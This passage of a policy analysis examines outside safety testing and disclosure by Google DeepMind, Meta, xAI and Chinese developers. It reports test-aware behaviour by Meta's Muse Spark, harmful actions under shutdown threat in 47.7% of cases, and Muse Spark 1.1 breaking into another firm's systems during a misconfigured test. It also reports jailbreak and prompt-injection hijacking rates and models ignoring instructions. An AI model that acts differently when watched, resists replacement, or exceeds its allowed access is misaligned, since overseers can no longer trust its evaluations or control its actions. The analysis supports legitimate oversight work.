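On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, whose signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but was also worried about other companies. OpenAI, for instance, had taken 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool earlier that year.

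The letter relied on paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, which asks companies to explain how outsiders, if any, take part in assessing risks. The letter called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and demanded that Google define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and state who tested each model and when.

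The letter was slightly unfair in complaining that Google had published only a minimal model card after a month, because by August Google had published both the 17-page document and the technical report. Its complaint about outside testers was much better founded, since Google had still not named any.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "as part of our development process" Google's models undergo checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March, though most readers would take the spokesperson's statement to mean that the institute had tested it before then. Google also named three testing firms, Apollo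 Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. TIME gives no dates for their work, so some of them may have tested the model before release.

The institute's access was therefore delayed, and its findings came too late to affect the release.

### Did an "experimental" release count?

Google had given its main defence in April, when Tulsee Doshi, who leads product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because the release was experimental. She said Google used such releases to make a model available in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. Google would publish a model card at the production launch, she said, describing tests it had already carried out.

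This argument has some merit. A developer that keeps changing a model would have to keep revising its card, and outsiders could waste time testing a version that is about to be replaced. A small trial with willing users is also a reasonable step between internal testing and a full launch.

But the release wasn't limited. Days before Doshi's interview, Google had given the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". If Google had already completed the safety tests, as it said, it could have published the results with a note that the model might change.

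The Seoul text does not define deployment, so Google has some room to argue that an experimental release does not count. If it does not, Google could give a model to hundreds of millions of people in March, send it to a government tester in April, launch the production version in June, and truthfully say that the government had tested the model before deployment. The promise to assess risks before deployment would then not protect the people who used the model that spring.

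The exemption could also be permanent. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only".

The duty in paragraph VIII to explain outsiders' involvement does not depend on how deployment is defined. Google said nothing about outside testers for the first 34 days, even when reporters asked. That is hard to reconcile with the commitment, although the text sets no deadline. The mention of unnamed testers on 28 April was probably just enough to comply. The text lets companies withhold sensitive commercial information, but whether a government had tested the model hardly qualifies, and Google eventually disclosed this to a magazine.

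Google's failure to give the British institute early access was the more serious safety problem, but it probably did not break the Seoul commitments. The commitments let companies decide when outside evaluations are appropriate, and they mention the companies' own governments first, which in Google's case means the US government. The lawmakers who wrote the letter therefore had a stronger case about what Google disclosed than they would have had about the late test.

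Google has a weaker defense under the White House commitments of 2023. There it promised reports on public releases of models more powerful than the existing frontier, and it advertised that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn thought the model was almost certainly covered. An experimental release to the public is still a public release, so Google could only argue that the pledge set no deadline for the report.

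### What changed with later models

Google reported on Gemini 3 Pro more promptly. It lists the model card's date as 18 November 2025, and a reader commenting on the blog thezvi welcomed the release of safety results alongside the public release. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published the same month, covers the severe risks in the company's safety framework, including biological and chemical weapons, hacking and automated AI research.

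The same reader was disappointed that Google had not named the organisations that did the outside testing. Some of the names appeared outside the safety documents, in a December post about Google DeepMind expanding its partnership with the British institute. The post listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the testers of the company's models, "including Gemini 3" (Google DeepMind, 2025).

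The lawmakers may have contributed to the faster report, but Google had other reasons to improve. It had signed the EU code that summer, and California had passed SB 53 in September. Both made it riskier to release a major model without documentation.

The Future of Life Institute recorded that Google did name outside testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose model card is dated February 2026. The names help readers judge the testers' expertise and ask them questions, but they don't show whether Google, which had the final say over the card, left out an unwelcome result.

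Google gives less detail about smaller releases. *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, a card from July 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for its approach to evaluation and its safety policies. This avoids repetition, but readers have to start with an older model's card to learn how Google tested the new one. The AI Agent Index, which records the safety practices behind AI agents, found a similar gap for the Gemini app, where Google mentions that "external raters" take part in red-teaming but does not identify them.

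### The Gemini 4 models

Google released its next major model much more cautiously. On 30 September 2026 it gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that Google was withholding it from the public for the time being. This was much closer to the limited trial that Doshi had described in 2025.

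Google's list dates the Argon card 13 October, though that could be the date of an update. Google published a post on the model's safety the same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). By then, the partners had had the model for 13 days.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far longer than the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has a general section on independent external testing and separate sections on outside tests for three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; and harmful manipulation. The EU code requires signatories to assess all three. Readers can now find the outside work on each danger beside Google's own, which they could not do in April 2025.

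Google's own tests still take up most of the space. Its main assessment of harmful manipulation runs to about 11 pages, while none of the four sections on outside testing, including the one on harmful manipulation, fills two. That is enough to identify a tester and summarise a result, but probably not to describe the methods in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat them. The short sections would matter less if the testers published full reports of their own.

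On 28 October, Google announced an even stronger model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that cyber defenders again got early access. A version of Google's list that runs to 5 November has no entry for Carbon, although Google may have published the model's safety results elsewhere.

Releases like these show a weakness in the lawmakers' definition of deployment. If a model counts as deployed only when the public can use it, a developer could give it to dozens of companies for months without having to give anyone a safety report. Limiting access protects the public from direct misuse, but the companies also rely on the model and could benefit from outside test results before they connect it to their networks.

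### Google and embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also supported the idea. Admitting them would be a large step for Google, since METR had not tested its monitoring from the inside in its review that spring.

Google's written policy would not require it to go further. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, last revised in April 2026, provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate". SB 53 requires Google to follow its framework, but California's attorney general could enforce almost nothing in a clause like this, because Google decides what is appropriate. A promise to let evaluators work inside the company for a fixed period, with access to its monitoring records, would be much easier to check.

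Under the White House accord, Google is due to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. It could do so without admitting the embedded evaluators that Hassabis supported.

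## Meta and xAI: refusals, late documents and later pledges

Until 2026, anyone could download Meta's leading models, called Llama, and test them without asking. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not allow this with their leading models. Meta could cite this access when critics accused it of avoiding outside scrutiny, but only while its best models were open. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted more of Europe's rules than Meta did, but much less is publicly documented about outside tests of its models.

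### What Llama's open weights let outsiders check

In a July 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models should be safer than closed ones because "the systems are more transparent and can be widely scrutinized". He compared open models with open-source software, which has a good security record partly because outsiders can look for its bugs.

For some important claims, he was right. A researcher who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests, and Meta can't shorten the test or redact the results. Another researcher can repeat the work on the same weights. Neither METR's agreement with Anthropic nor Apollo's with OpenAI gives an evaluator that much freedom to publish.

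Open weights let outsiders check only the versions of a model that Meta releases. In April 2025, Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick had the second-highest score on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which nobody could download. The version that Meta released later placed 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement and said that it tries out many variants. Open weights helped to expose the gap, because LMArena could test the released model, but they couldn't show how Meta had achieved the higher score. Meta also published test results for a larger model, Behemoth, which was still in training. It didn't release Behemoth's weights alongside the results, so outsiders couldn't check them.

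Llama's weights also contain no information about how Meta runs its own services. In August 2025, Reuters obtained leaked internal rules for Meta's chatbots that had permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. Nobody could have found the rules by studying Llama.

### The refusal to sign the EU code

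On 18 July 2025, eight days after the European Commission published its code of practice, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign it. He wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also expected the code to hold back AI in Europe and hurt European companies that build products on the models. More than 40 large European businesses had raised the same concern that month when they asked the Commission to pause the Act.

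Meta's complaint about the code's scope has some basis, because the code usually requires outside evaluators and the Act does not. Kaplan's post didn't single out this requirement, so it may not have been Meta's main objection. Still, Meta did not sign the safety chapter alone, as xAI did two weeks later while rejecting the rest of the code.

Meta's decision not to sign the code is the clearest documented refusal in the two companies' records. Meta refused to promise outside testing on a regulator's terms, though it did not rule out all outside testing and later brought in several outside testers. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that do not sign could face more requests for information. Meta could therefore end up telling officials more than the signatories do, without the public learning any more.

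### Meta's safety framework and the move to closed models

Meta met the only Seoul pledge that had a deadline by publishing its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the framework among the documents that companies produced under the Seoul pledges. It covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would not release a high-risk model unless it could reduce the risk, and would stop developing a model whose risk was critical.

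A newer version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, adds the danger that people lose control of a model. Meta's own executives still decide whether a model meets the thresholds. For Muse Spark, the first of Meta's new generation of models, the key decision-makers were the company's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Meta create a way to audit the framework.

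Meta also stopped openly releasing its leading models with Muse Spark, which came out in April 2026. Zuckerberg had hinted at the change the previous July, when he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The first version had no interface for outside developers, so anyone without a private arrangement could use it only through Meta's consumer products, with every safeguard switched on. Outsiders had been able to download Meta's earlier leading models, but they now had less access than most developers give their paying customers. Meta warned that its results for the consumer products held only near the launch date, because the system behind them may change frequently.

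Meta had a good safety reason to withhold the weights. It judged that without safeguards, Muse Spark would probably reach its "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons. If Meta had released the weights, anyone with modest skill could have trained the model to stop refusing. Meta left tests of such retraining out of its report because it assumed that users would not have the weights. That assumption is reasonable only if nobody steals them, and Meta's description of how it protects them is one of the claims for which outsiders now have to take Meta's word.

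### Who tested Muse Spark

Closing the model made formal arrangements with testers much more important, and Meta made some. The security testing company Irregular announced one in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) describes how Meta used a set of tests that the university's researchers had helped to develop. The table covers the outside work for which some details are public.

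| Outside group | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Tested a near-final version for misalignment | The highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen |
| Irregular | Ran two of its own sets of hacking tests | No successes on the harder set, according to Meta |
| External human red team | Tried to get past the safeguards | A handful of working jailbreaks; Meta fixed most of them before launch |
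| Gray Swan | Tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could hijack the model | Attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time, against 1.2% or less for three rivals |
| University of Maryland | Helped to develop PropensityBench, which puts models under simulated pressure | Meta's scientists ran these tests themselves |

The last row is not external verification, because a developer that runs an outsider's test itself still controls how the test is run and what is reported. The red team's work is the best example of outside testing that came early enough to matter, because it found flaws and Meta fixed most of them before the public could use the product. Meta also deserves credit for publishing the Gray Swan result and some unflattering results of its own. In one test of whether models take harmful actions when threatened with shutdown or replacement, Muse Spark did so 47.7% of the time,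 while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

Irregular, at least, has been able to publish its results. But it opens its post by saying how happy it is to have started working with Meta, and a supplier is unlikely to criticize a new customer harshly.

In Apollo's scenarios, the model often wrote that it had spotted an "alignment trap", and it gave the fact that someone was testing it as a reason to be honest. This is the most important finding because it affects how far the other results can be trusted. Meta disclosed it in the launch announcement and then investigated. It found that awareness of being evaluated had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or had influenced the decision to launch. In Meta's own tests, 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks showed the model voicing suspicion that it was being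 evaluated, compared with 2.0% of samples from internal ones. Meta therefore suggested that publicly available test material may have contributed to this awareness.

This explanation is plausible for public benchmarks, which the model may have read about during training. It is less plausible for Apollo's results, which came from Apollo's internal evaluations. Those evaluations may have resembled tests that Apollo had published, or the model may be good at recognising tests of any kind. The low rate on Meta's internal tests may understate how often the model suspected a test, because it counts only the suspicions that the model wrote down. Settling the question would require access to several checkpoints and to the training data, and Meta has not said that it gave Apollo either.

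Meta was a little late with the full evidence. The university's article shows that the model was out by 16 April, but the safety report is dated 28 April. Before the general launch, Meta had given early checkpoints to a small percentage of its users, after a preliminary safety assessment and with protections against chemical and biological misuse. Apollo tested a near-final version, so some members of the public probably had an earlier version before Apollo reported its findings. This trial was much more limited than Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta promised to disclose relevant incidents from any such trials of future models.

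Meta also promised further reports if it released new versions or used the model in substantially different ways, and it has published at least two. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents, though Meta repeated only some of the original tests. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers an update that Meta opened to outside developers through a programming interface. That release restored some ordinary access, because researchers can now run thousands of automated tests on a Muse model without Meta's invitation, though they still can't see its weights.

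### The testing accident of August 2026

News emerged on 6 August 2026 that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The most specific account is the OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), an AI-generated summary that does not represent the organisation's official views. It attributes the accident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, which was running the test. The mistake gave the model internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability and modified the other company's systems.

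Meta described this as exactly the same problem with test environments that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to The Next Web (2026), which interpreted this as Meta presenting it as a known type of failure rather than a new cause for alarm. The comparison seems fair about the cause. But if the problem was already known, it is unclear why nobody had checked the settings, and a familiar cause is little consolation to the company whose systems the model altered.

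The accident also complicates the case for outside testing. Evaluators have to give a model real tools to find out whether it is dangerous, and each additional firm that does so increases the chance that someone will leave a connection open. The Next Web called this a governance problem as well as a technical one. Besides access and publication, an evaluator's contract should probably cover who secures the test environment and who must report a failure.

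Irregular could not provide an independent account of an accident it helped cause. OpenAI had METR and Redwood Research investigate its own, larger incident, but METR lists no similar investigation at Meta. There is no public sign that anyone asked for one, so this is a gap in the evidence rather than a refusal.

### xAI's draft framework

xAI had also promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. On 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened, it published an eight-page draft. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, and xAI said it would release a revised version within three months. The date, 10 May, passed without a new version or any comment on the company's official channels, as TechCrunch reported a few days later.

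The draft arrived on time, but it covered no existing model, so outsiders had nothing to check. The promised revision therefore mattered more. xAI published it on 20 August, 102 days late, as its Risk Management Framework, and does not seem to have explained the delay.

In its final framework, xAI said it might redact what it published to protect public safety, national security or its intellectual property, but would give unredacted versions to relevant and qualified outside red teams or government agencies. This promise could be valuable, since most developers' evaluators have to negotiate for such material. However, xAI decides who is relevant and qualified, and no outsider has publicly confirmed receiving anything under this clause.

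### The release of Grok 4

In the meantime, xAI had released Grok 4, its new leading model, on 9 July 2025. The company said the model outperformed its rivals on several difficult benchmarks, but published no safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible". Both worked for competitors, but anyone could check their main complaint, that xAI had not published a report.

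The fullest reply came from Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and directs the Center for AI Safety. He wrote that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI may have kept its Seoul promise to assess risks before deploying a model, but at that point the public had only his statement and no test results.

xAI published a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the release and on the same day as the final framework. That timing weakens at least one of the framework's thresholds. xAI committed to keeping its models' rate of dishonesty below one in two on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure, and reported that Grok 4's rate was 43%. A threshold means more when a company sets it before it knows the score. It is also a very undemanding one, since a model could lie in 49% of the test's cases and pass.

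Because MASK is public, outsiders can at least repeat that test on the released model. About three weeks after the launch, the outside evaluator METR estimated that Grok 4 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person nearly two hours. Such measurements help the public judge a model's abilities, but this one came too late to affect the release.

xAI has been more open than most developers about one part of its product. In May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, it began publishing Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. When Grok posted praise of Hitler the day before Grok 4's launch, reporters could point to a published line that told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed the line. It later blamed the episode mainly on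 outdated code elsewhere in the system, which readers of the published prompts couldn't have inspected. Like Llama's weights, the prompts let outsiders check what the company had chosen to release and left them guessing about the rest.

### Signing one chapter of the EU code

On 31 July 2025, after launching Grok 4 but before publishing its card, xAI said it would sign the EU code's safety and security chapter, which requires outside testing. It declined the other two chapters, though its stated reasons did not concern outside testing. It described other parts of the Act and the code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions as "clearly over-reach".

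On paper, this puts xAI well ahead of Meta. But the public can hardly tell whether xAI has used outside evaluators or, if it hasn't, whether it had good reasons, because signatories justify any exception mainly to officials.

### Outside tests of later Grok models

SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI, which Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026) called the "cash-burning owner of chatbot Grok". The combined business has kept releasing models, including Grok 4.5 in July under the name SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*.

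There is little evidence that outsiders tested these models before release. The Future of Life Institute had found none by June 2026. METR's list of evaluation reports includes no Grok or Muse models, although Meta took part in METR's spring review.

None of this proves that xAI turned evaluators away. The American government's testers, with whom xAI had signed an agreement, may have examined Grok 4.5 without publishing anything. xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, which asked about outside testing before release. An answer could have cleared up much of the doubt, but failing to reply to a survey is less serious than refusing a test.

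The institute's reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If they are right, an outside evaluator would have trouble finding the right people to question. A small or overstretched team might also explain the late documents better than a policy of secrecy would, though xAI has not offered that explanation.

### Musk's proposals and what followed

Musk has publicly supported outside scrutiny, but his ideas about who should do it have changed. In July 2026 he proposed that the leading developers check one another. Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* reports that he wanted them to hold a call every few weeks and give rivals a week or two with each new model before release, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". Under his plan, the government would step in only if a company flagged a security problem that the developer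 was not working to fix. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could do the checking.

Rivals have the expertise, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already shown by testing each other's released models. A week or two is at least as long as many evaluators have been given. The plan's weakness is that a developer could avoid triggering government action by saying it was working on the problem, and the only people in a position to disagree would be competitors who expected the same treatment for their next model.

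On 12 September, Musk backed a more demanding idea, Dario Amodei's pledge to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that Musk and Sam Altman both expressed support within hours of the pledge and said they were willing to meet Amodei. Ough suggested that the plan might last because it could ease pressure on the companies from legislators. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum cited Musk's post among the calls from company leaders for embedding outside organisations. It cited no such calls from Meta.

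OpenAI announced agreements with assessors two months later, but by early December neither xAI nor Meta had publicly named an embedded evaluator, described terms for one or given a date. Neither had publicly rejected the idea, so outsiders can say only that Musk's support for the plan has not yet led to any visible arrangement. Meta had made no comparable promise.

An evaluator embedded at Meta would face an extra difficulty. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonably well but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The evaluator would need a clear written exemption for staff who speak to it, or they might tell it very little.

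Both companies have instead committed to the weaker arrangement in the White House accord. At the signing, Zuckerberg spoke of several layers of auditing and controls and of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That confidence will depend on the public seeing some of what the auditors find, but the accord does not require the auditor's report to go beyond the board.

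Stan lists SpaceX, not xAI, among the six companies that agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite network, so its auditor's contract will have to state that it covers Grok's training and the AI agents SpaceX uses internally. Otherwise the company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm that examines neither.

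## Chinese developers: few pledges to outsiders, many open weights

The White House asked no Chinese developer to sign its 2026 accord, so the accord's end-of-December deadline for hiring an external auditor doesn't apply to them. Chinese developers have made few promises of their own about outside scrutiny. But many of the leading ones publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run tests that American developers mostly allow only by contract.

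### The three that joined the Seoul commitments

Zhipu, the Beijing company now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer among the sixteen companies named in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR also lists MiniMax and 01.AI as having agreed to the commitments, so both must have joined after the summit.

All three had therefore committed to publishing a safety framework. As of late 2025, METR listed none from them, and the Future of Life Institute still found none from Zhipu in June 2026. MiniMax or 01.AI may have published one since, or published one in Chinese that METR missed. METR's list of signatories without a framework also included some outside China, such as Mistral, Inflection in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

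Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that the organisers approached several other Chinese companies about signing before the summit. Singer thinks their absence may not have meant a lack of interest, because China often launches a domestic version of an international initiative before it joins the original. It launched a domestic version seven months after the Seoul summit.

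### The industry alliance's commitments

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* came out in December 2024 with 17 signatories. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, as well as the three companies that had joined the Seoul commitments. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not among the 17.

The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more transparent and do safety research. They said "simulation and red-teaming experts" would rigorously test models before each release or update, but not whether those experts should come from outside the company. The testing promise gives priority to general reasoning and to reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, and does not mention weapons or hacking.

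Much of the Chinese version's wording resembles the Seoul text, and Singer thinks Seoul directly inspired it. But it has no equivalent of the Seoul clause that requires companies to explain outsiders' role, and a signatory could keep every promise in it without giving outsiders access to a model. It also sets no deadline for a safety framework, and it calls for companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines", whereas the Seoul text calls for thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable.

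The Chinese commitments have one advantage over the American pledges in their close state backing. The alliance works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, and the ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the text. Singer points out that an earlier pledge from the alliance laid the groundwork for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The ministry may later help to regulate the companies, so they have a reason to satisfy its officials, though not necessarily to tell the public anything.

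In July 2025, seven months after signing, DeepSeek and other large signatories disclosed how they had implemented the commitments, and CAICT has a Chinese-language website on the subject. These disclosures are the companies' own accounts, like Anthropic's page listing its White House commitments, so they are not outside verification. Still, a reader who searches only in English will underestimate how much Chinese developers have disclosed.

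CAICT also tests models itself and published the first results of a safety benchmark in April 2024. A newer body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, could eventually do more. Leading Chinese institutions launched it around the Paris summit in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes Chinese work on catastrophic risks as being at a very early stage and calls the association "potentially a kernel of important things to come".

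### What the Chinese state checks before release

Chinese law sets stricter requirements than American law for chatbots before their public release. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Most general-purpose chatbots fall into that category. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, handles the filings and publishes a list of the services it has accepted. Officials can also require a company to explain its training data and algorithms.

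A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260-003, set out in February 2024 what the assessment should cover. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and going on to discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. The company may do the assessment itself or hire a third party, and it needs to pass three main tests of the model's answers:

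- On at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from a larger bank, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- On at least 300 questions that the model ought to refuse, it must refuse at least 95%.
- On at least 300 questions that it ought to answer, including some about China's political system and culture, it may refuse no more than 5%.

The third test stops a company from passing the second by building a model that won't discuss China at all.

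This is a kind of external verification, since the regulator is independent of the company and can keep a service off the market. The American government had no comparable standing power in 2023 and has only improvised one since. But the Chinese tests mostly check what a chatbot will say to the public. A model could pass all three and still be able to break into a bank's network, because the tests don't check for that ability. TC260-003 tells developers to watch for longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but it sets no pass mark for them.

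The law also exempts models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. It therefore doesn't require checks on AI agents used inside a company, which METR examined at four American developers. Outsiders can see from the regulator's list that a service passed, but not how it scored.

The state's concerns may be widening. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee, at its July 2024 plenum, made setting up oversight systems for AI safety a national priority and grouped the subject with biosecurity and natural disasters. If the pre-release assessment came to include hacking or biological weapons, it would overlap substantially with UK AISI's tests and would have legal force.

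### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, a foreign government can examine its models without asking the company. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

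CAISI found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

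One objection to these tests is that a rival government ran them and wanted a particular result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced them by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Trump's AI Action Plan ordered the evaluations, and Lutnick's department also promotes American technology abroad. Testers with these interests could choose benchmarks that suit American models or put more effort into attacking Chinese ones.

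Because the weights are open, anyone who doubts CAISI's results, including DeepSeek or a university in Shanghai, can download the same files and repeat the public tests. Nobody can check an American government test of an unreleased OpenAI model this way. For CAISI's private benchmarks, however, outsiders have to trust CAISI about both the questions and the scores.

### How far behind is DeepSeek V4?

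CAISI's later reports describe their methods in more detail, and their conclusions are harder to attribute to national pride. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated it was about eight months behind the best American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model seemed only about two months behind.

CAISI used a method from educational testing to combine its results. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. A lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. So if DeepSeek V4 would solve a task 50% of the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

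The size of the gap depends on which tests are used. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 got 90% and Opus 4.6 got 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek V4 got 44% and Opus 4.6 got 60%. This may be because a model saw the public questions or close copies of them in training, or because DeepSeek reported the subjects its model is good at. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which leaves it less room to cherry-pick.

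CAISI also published findings that favoured Chinese companies. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against Z.ai's model. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt Z.ai recommended, and the scores would have been 5–10% lower without it. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up properly.

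That report's comparison of safeguards is less even. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers rather than through Z.ai's commercial service, but it tested the American models with their companies' filters on. CAISI warns that Z.ai's service might have given different results. The test is fair for someone who plans to download GLM-5.2, because the weights come without Z.ai's filters, but it is weak evidence that Z.ai protects its own customers less well than OpenAI does.

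### Testers outside the American government

Britain has since co-published one of these evaluations. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. The timing was useful because Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

The testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once, which shows that it can, but one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders, and the model's safeguards never interfered.

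Without the weights, the two institutes could run only some of their hacking tests, a limit they attributed to how Kimi K3 was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so that estimate was less precise than their estimates for other models.

Britain is an American ally, and someone who distrusts the American government may not find the British government much more convincing. A wider range of testers examined Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Z.ai reported that the model scored 54.4% on a test of writing working attacks, more than double its predecessor's score. Japan's AI safety institute also found that this ability had more than doubled in its own evaluation, published on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The private firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage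 attacks at least once, the best result it had seen from an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute earlier in the year that it had commissioned no outside testing. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that by August the company was running trials of GLM-5.3 with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The trials found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. That is impressive evidence of what the model can do, but finding bugs in other people's software is not much of a test of the model's safeguards.

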